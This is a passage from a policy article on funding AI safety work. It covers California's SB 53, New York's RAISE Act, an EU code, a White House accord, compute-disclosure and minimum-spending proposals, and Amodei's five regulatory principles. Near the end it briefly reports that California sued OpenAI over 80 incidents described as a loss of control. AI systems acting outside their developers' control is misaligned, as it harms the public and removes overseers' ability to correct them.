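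Six people can also read only a small part of what a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they will spend most of their time just keeping up. He would judge the arrangement by whether their number grows as the models become more capable.

### What the law requires

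California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a single violation. Anthropic took in $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require published frameworks and reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law sets a minimum for safety spending or makes developers disclose it.

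Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate staff, money and compute, but the code does not specify amounts. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised monitoring, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

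SB 53 could help protect safety budgets if a developer committed in its framework to spend a set share of its budget on safety, because the developer could then be fined for spending less. Few developers are likely to make that commitment, given the risk of a fine. Anthropic already has a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its main scaling policy, which thezvi sees as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use.

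Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their compute accounts, first in their SB 53 frameworks and later in financial reports or under a law with serious penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers carefully if they could be punished for errors. Disclosure alone would not stop a company from spending very little on safety, but it would let the head of a safety team compare the company's figure with those of its rivals.

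A legal minimum would go further. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research done in the open. If every developer had to meet the same minimum, no company would fall behind its rivals by complying. But regulators would have to define safety research, inspect the records and find any compute that a company had not reported. A single minimum could also force a company whose safety research needed little compute to waste some.

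Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation in November 2026. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it approves, would audit models and could block their training, use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
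- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build more capable ones.
- Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

None of the five sets a safety budget or requires a company to publish one. The second and fifth would work like the conditions in a safety framework, except that a company could not rewrite them when a launch was due. Capability researchers could not then train a model until the safety work was finished, so they would have a reason to support safety teams well before the product was ready to sell.

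The waiting period could also help safety researchers directly. During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, safety and security researchers can use a new model that the company has found safe for internal use, while teams building the next model cannot. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would extend that advantage, although companies might use the time to sell the new model or to prepare their next training run with older models.

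Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Liability makes a developer pay for some of the damage it does to outsiders, which gives its managers a financial reason to budget for preventing it. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Damages could make other developers spend more on prevention, but a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a large enough accident could cost more than any developer can pay.
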